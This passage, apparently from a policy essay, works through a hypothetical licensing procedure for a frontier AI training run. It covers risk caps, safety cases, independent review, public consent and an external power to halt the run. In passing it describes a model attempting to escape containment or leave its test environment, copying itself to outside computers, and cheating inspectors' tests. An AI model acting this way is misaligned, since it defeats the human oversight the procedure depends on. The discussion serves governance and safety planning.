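The proposals can be combined into one procedure. Suppose a company wants to train its largest model yet. The numbers in this example are made up. A legislature has already capped the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10,000 over the next ten years. That limits each person's yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of HSE's limit for members of the public. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell as saying that governments neglect their duty if they leave this kind of decision to private companies.

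The company first submits a safety case that covers training, testing and internal use as well as release. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that mainly concern release, because engineers trust an aircraft on the basis of careful decisions throughout its design and construction, not just because it didn't crash during tests. The company argues that the model will probably lack the ability to escape, that containment would stop an attempt, and that staff could end the run in time. It calculates that if all this is right, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 million.

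Reviewers whom the company did not choose then estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 if it is. Allowing for this model error raises the total risk for the run to about 1 in 100,000.

The regulator compares that figure with the run's share of the total risk limit. It reserves half of the limit for stolen models and secret projects and expects 50 runs of this size over the decade, so each run may carry a risk of one in a million. This run's risk is ten times that. Nearly all of the risk comes from model error, so lowering the calculated figure would hardly reduce it.

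The company develops a second safety argument, which also has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. If the two arguments were independent, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that both were flawed, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 9 million. The reviewers point out that both partly depend on being able to read the model's reasoning. They estimate that if one argument is flawed, there is a 5% chance that the other is too. The total risk is then about 1 in 2 million, which is within the company's share.

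A 1 in 2 million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 4,000 expected deaths. The company hopes the model will lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, while the regulator finds that three more months of safety work would halve the risk. If the treatments were certain, a three-month delay would prevent about 2,000 expected deaths, but 25,000 people would die waiting for treatment. If the chance that the model leads to the treatments is below about 8%, waiting saves more lives in expectation. The regulator should not simply rely on the company's estimate of that chance, and it should also ask whether a smaller model could produce the same treatments.

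The government then seeks consent. It publishes the estimates, the reviewers' objections and the alternatives, in keeping with HSE's belief that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, the British Parliament defines the public attitude to major hazards in the process industries, in consultation with people who may benefit or be harmed. A national parliament can't speak for the rest of the world, so an international body would also have to approve the run, perhaps on condition that poor countries get cheap access to any treatments.

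Somebody outside the company must have the power to stop the run. The regulator decides beforehand which events will end it, such as an attempt by the model to leave its test environment or new evidence that undermines the safety case. Staff rehearse the shutdown and plan how to protect the model's weights afterwards. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quotes Russell comparing such requirements to a barrier across a racetrack, which a developer may cross only after showing that its system has the necessary safety properties.

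Under a total limit, a company also cannot defend its run by saying that a rival would do the same, because the rival's run would count toward the same limit. But if companies outside the regulator's control have already pushed the risk above the limit, the regulator cannot approve any run, even one that would make everyone safer. The legislature could exempt runs that lower the total risk, but every company would then claim the exemption, and the estimates behind such claims are easy to adjust.

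### What the five views would change

People with different views of risk would object to different parts of this procedure.

| View | Main change |
|---|---|
| Technical conditions are enough | Drop the numerical limit and the public decision, and let the run start once the safety case has survived review |
| Multiply probability by the stakes | Replace the fixed limit with a comparison of expected gains and losses |
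| Caution comes first | Stop relying on probabilities that nobody can support, and refuse the run while catastrophe remains a realistic outcome |
| Consent and fairness | Ask the public before setting the limit, and check that the run is a good prospect for each person |
| Delay costs lives | Count deaths during the review, give the regulator a deadline, and accept a higher limit |

They would disagree most about the company's original application, with its risk of 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks technical conditions are enough might have accepted its safety case without asking for a second argument. A defender of precaution might reject the improved application too, because the reviewers had no reliable data for their figures.

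Defenders of expected value would disagree about the original risk, depending on whether they count future people. The risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, fewer than the number of lives the treatments would save in a year if they worked, so someone who counts only living people could approve it. They might also object that the extra safety work would delay the treatments. Someone who includes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible future people would put the expected loss at 100 billion lives, and could approve the run only if it also made humanity more likely to survive other dangers.

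Supporters of consent would object that the public votes too late, after the company has designed the model and the legislature has fixed the limit. If people had a say at the beginning, they might choose to use the whole risk allowance for medical research and give none of it to a company that wanted a better chatbot.

### When nobody can give a probability

The procedure depends most heavily on the reviewers' two guesses, the 1 in 100 chance of a flaw and the 1 in 1,000 risk if there is one. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why such figures are easier to find for a nuclear reactor. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor could fail, divide each into smaller events, such as a pump failure, and combine the estimated probabilities of those events. Frontier AI has general abilities and works in open-ended settings, so nobody can draw up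 a comparable list. The European Union's code of practice for AI nevertheless calls on developers to estimate the gravest risks with "state of the art" methods, which it does not define.

Suppose the reviewers will say only that the chance of a flaw is between 1% and 20%, and that the risk if there is a flaw is between one in a million and one in ten. The total risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 50 million to 2%. The company's share of one in a million falls inside that range, so the regulator cannot tell whether the run meets the limit.

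A range of estimates can still be enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable if the whole range lies on one side of the limit. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for tracing the ways an AI system could cause harm, placing the risk in broad bands, and writing down the assumptions. Such a band would be enough to reject a run whose risk was between 1% and 10%, and could also be enough to approve a weak model that clearly lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

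For the cases in between, safety regulators offer stricter rules. When the likelihood of an accident is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and focuses on the consequences. If the consequence is extinction, this rule would forbid the run. ONR asks nuclear operators to show that severe accidents are "practically eliminated", meaning either physically impossible or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. Meeting a numerical target is not enough to show this. AI developers could probably meet ONR's standard only for weak models.

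Governments could also draw red lines, as they have with chemical and biological weapons. They might ban any model that can copy itself to outside computers, whatever the estimated chance that it would do so. A red line removes the need to calculate a probability for each run, but governments still have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to ban, and inspectors need tests that a model cannot cheat.

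The rest of the procedure can go ahead without a probability. The regulator can look for safer alternatives, the public can vote, and staff can rehearse a shutdown. But voters would have to accept or refuse a risk that nobody could describe to them. If the regulator refuses every run that lacks a probability, it imposes the ban that some defenders of precaution would welcome. If it allows the run in the example, it may be accepting a 2% chance of catastrophe from a single model, which is as much as Aaronson would accept from all AI development.
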